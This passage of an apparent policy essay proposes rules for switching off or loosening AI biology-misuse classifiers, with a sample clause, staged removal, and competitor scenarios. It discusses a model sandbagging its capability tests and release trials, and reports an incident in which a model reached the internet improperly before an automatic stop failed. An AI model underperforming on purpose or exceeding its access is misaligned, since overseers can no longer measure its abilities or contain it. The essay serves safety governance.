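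Few companies have anyone suited to the role. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve frameworks a score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and gave seven a zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but under its 2025 policy that officer decided jointly with the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue.

An outside reviewer who depends on the company for data and fees may give in to it. An independent reviewer loses nothing if an unnecessary classifier stays in place, but will be blamed if removing it leads to harm, and so has a strong incentive to refuse the removal. A written standard of evidence and a deadline for a reasoned answer limit both problems.

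The developer can also publish its reasons and evidence some weeks before a change takes effect, so that outside scientists have time to find a mistake while the classifier is still on. Stelling and colleagues found that some company commitments had weakened over time, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a change log and stated reasons. They also note that an explicit limit on acceptable risk gives people something to compare a change with.

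Advance notice has a drawback specific to misuse, because attackers learn when a classifier will be removed. The developer may also have to withhold the dangerous details of its tests, which are often the details a critic needs. And unless someone has the power to delay the change, the company can publish the notice, read the objections and make the change anyway.

### Replacing a safeguard, or lowering it in steps

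The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. Companies use the first to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, and the second to judge whether the model is acceptable to train or release with protections in place. A stand-down based on a novice trial means reassessing whether the model has the dangerous ability. Replacing a safeguard with one of equal strength does not, so the developer can do it without proving that the model is harmless.

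This does require measuring how strong a safeguard is, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, doubt that companies have rigorous ways to do so. One workable method is to have the same attackers spend the same effort on the old classifier and the new one. Anthropic has built some of what this needs. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It reported in October that it had met this goal with an automated system.

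Two classifiers with the same overall score can have different gaps, so they have to be compared subject by subject. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's classifier, it kept its blocks on dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. A single score for biology would not show whether those blocks had held.

A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the company could apparently rely on interim measures "more or less" indefinitely, because it had no rule for what to do if it could not meet the full standard. An expiry date for interim measures would prevent this.

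A developer that wants to remove a safeguard can remove it for a few users first and wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence for new models, which go from sealed research environments to employees and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. Loosening a classifier in steps limits how many people can exploit a mistake, if the developer notices it and reverses the step.

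*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps estimating the risk from its AI assistant. If the risk rises too far, the developer has one month to improve its safeguards or coordinate with others, and may restrict access if the risk stays high. But the developer doesn't have to restrict access, and a month is a long time if a jailbreak is already circulating.

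Automatic returns can also fail. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours because the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, as Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the improper internet access. With biological weapons there may be no flag, since someone who gets useful advice from the model has no reason to reveal it.

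### A sample clause

The following clause combines these designs for the biology model's classifier. It is an illustration, and no company has adopted it.

1. **Activation.** The developer runs the classifier if the model scores 50 or more on the monthly test, or if the head of safety cannot rule out that the model significantly helps novices make a biological weapon. The head of safety can activate it alone.
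2. **Replacement.** The developer may change the classifier if, in every subject it covers, the new version lets through no more dangerous requests than the version in force at activation. The same attackers test both with the same effort.
3. **Release.** The developer may apply to remove the classifier after six months. It needs a trial, registered in advance, that compares novices using the unprotected model with novices using the internet and no AI. The upper limit of the trial's 95 per cent range must show less than 1.5 times the success rate. Outside testers, who may retrain the model, must also find no dangerous ability that the trial missed. The developer reports every trial it starts.
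4. **Signatures.** The head of safety and an outside evaluator must both sign. The evaluator sees all the results and gives a reasoned answer within 60 days of receiving the first of them. The developer publishes the evidence 30 days before the change.
5. **Steps.** The developer removes the classifier for a tenth of users for three months, then for everyone. It keeps its logs and keeps the classifier ready to run.
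6. **Restoration.** The classifier returns within a day if new evidence meets the activation standard, if the logs show weapons work, or if the logging fails. Either signatory can order this alone.
7. **Review.** Both signatories review the classifier every year. It continues unless they agree to release it.

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through an earlier commitment about a model that could guide a novice to a chemical or biological weapon. The activation wording here follows Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, the fixed comparison in item 2 follows the Frontier Model Forum's idea of a static standard, and the steps resemble OpenAI's. The numbers, the two signatures and the combination are invented for this example.

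The trial in item 3 is demanding but possible. If half the internet group succeeds at a typical laboratory step and the model gives no help, a trial with about 130 people in each group has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the limit. Judging novices on whole projects would take more than ten times as many people, because very few novices complete one. Hong and colleagues' trial would not meet the limit, because the range around its estimate of 1.4 times reached 2.62.

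### When the model turns out to be weak

Suppose the model scores 52 in January and the developer switches the classifier on. A nine-month trial finds that novices with the model succeed 1.02 times as often as those without it, with an upper limit of about 1.3. The outside testers find nothing more, and the evaluator signs before the trial's report is final. The developer publishes the evidence in October, then removes the classifier for a tenth of users in November and for everyone in February. By then the classifier has run for 13 months, and the model has 11 months left on sale.

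That is slow, but the clause still discourages activation less than a ratchet would. With the costs from the decision model and a nine-month trial, a simple reversible trigger is worth activating when the chance of danger is above 10 per cent. The threshold rises to about 13 per cent with this clause and about 20 per cent with a ratchet.

In a simpler case, if a staff member entered another model's score by mistake and noticed a week later, the clause would still require the developer to run the whole trial. The clause needs an eighth item that allows both signatories to cancel an activation based on an error in the record, and then requires a fresh assessment. The Clean Water Act makes a similar exception for technical mistakes. The item should cover errors such as a wrong file or a faulty calculation, but not disagreement about the test method. Otherwise, the developer will describe every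 unwelcome result as a mistake.

### When a competitor has no safeguards

Suppose the classifier is on and a competitor releases a stronger biology model without one. Nothing changes under the clause, because the trial compares the developer's model with the internet and no AI. The competitor's release therefore cannot improve the result.

Whether this is sensible depends on how many attackers would use the other model. In the earlier illustration, 2 novices in 100 succeed without AI, 10 with the developer's unprotected model and 25 with the competitor's. If 40 of the 100 know about the competitor's model and can use it, about 11 succeed when the developer keeps its classifier and 16 when it removes the classifier. If all 100 can use the competitor's model, 25 succeed either way.

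Williams and colleagues at GovAI list three conditions under which lowering protection would leave the risk of misuse unchanged: attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The argument that lowering protection adds no risk is weaker still for loss of control of an AI system. If one unsafe model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, a second could roughly double that chance.

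The developer would also have to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and less protected. Anthropic struggled for months to classify even its own Opus 4. Williams and colleagues note that companies often keep their protections confidential, so outsiders may underestimate them. Overestimating a rival's model or underestimating its safeguards would push a company towards weakening its own safeguards, as does competitive pressure. A company that loosens its safeguards may also face greater legal liability, because it can hardly call a harm unforeseeable after recognising the risk.

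The clause works badly when nearly every attacker can switch to another model, because the classifier then blocks vaccine researchers while preventing almost nothing. In that case the company will be tempted to repeal the whole policy. A ninth item could move the review earlier when a model that makes switching easy is released, in line with the triggers in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. If the outside evaluator finds that switching is easy and that combining the models adds nothing, both signatories may suspend the classifier for six months. The classifier returns after that unless they renew the suspension, much as WTO rules limit how long a government may keep an emergency tariff.

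Even with an expiry date and an independent signature, the least careful company could still influence everyone else. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which one defector sets the standard, and of slower risk creep. The two requirements slow both processes but cannot stop them if several companies release unprotected models in the same year. In that case, an industry-wide rule would help more than any wording in one company's policy.

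### When the model underperformed in its tests

In the last case, the model is dangerous but sandbags. If it sandbags from the start, it may score 38 on the monthly test and never set off the numerical trigger. The head of safety can still activate the classifier on doubt alone, for example because the model does well on ordinary biology but oddly badly on the dangerous questions. Without such a sign, the clause has no effect until a better method reveals the ability.

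Sandbagging during the release trial is worse. The model gives the novices poor advice, so the trial finds no effect, and a larger trial makes that wrong result more convincing. Only the outside testers can catch the problem, because they are allowed to retrain the model until it gives its best answers. Their right to retrain it is therefore the most important term in the clause for a developer to keep.

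Suppose they miss it too, and five months after the first step a new technique raises the score to 58. The developer restores the classifier within a day. Only a tenth of users had the unprotected model for the first three months, so if attackers are spread evenly among users, the exposure equals about 2.3 months of full release instead of 5. The developer can reduce the exposure further by choosing vetted laboratories for the first step.

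The clause doesn't cover what happened during those five months. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes a stricter rule from an older edition. If a deployed model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. A tenth item should at least require the developer to search its logs from the unprotected period and pass any evidence of weapons work to the authorities.

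The signatories should also discard the earlier clean results, including those for related models that the developer tested in the same way. Before the next release, the testers need a method that would have exposed the sandbagging, and they should try it on this model first. The developer should rehearse restoring the classifier too, because OpenAI's staff discovered during a real incident that their automatic stop did not work.
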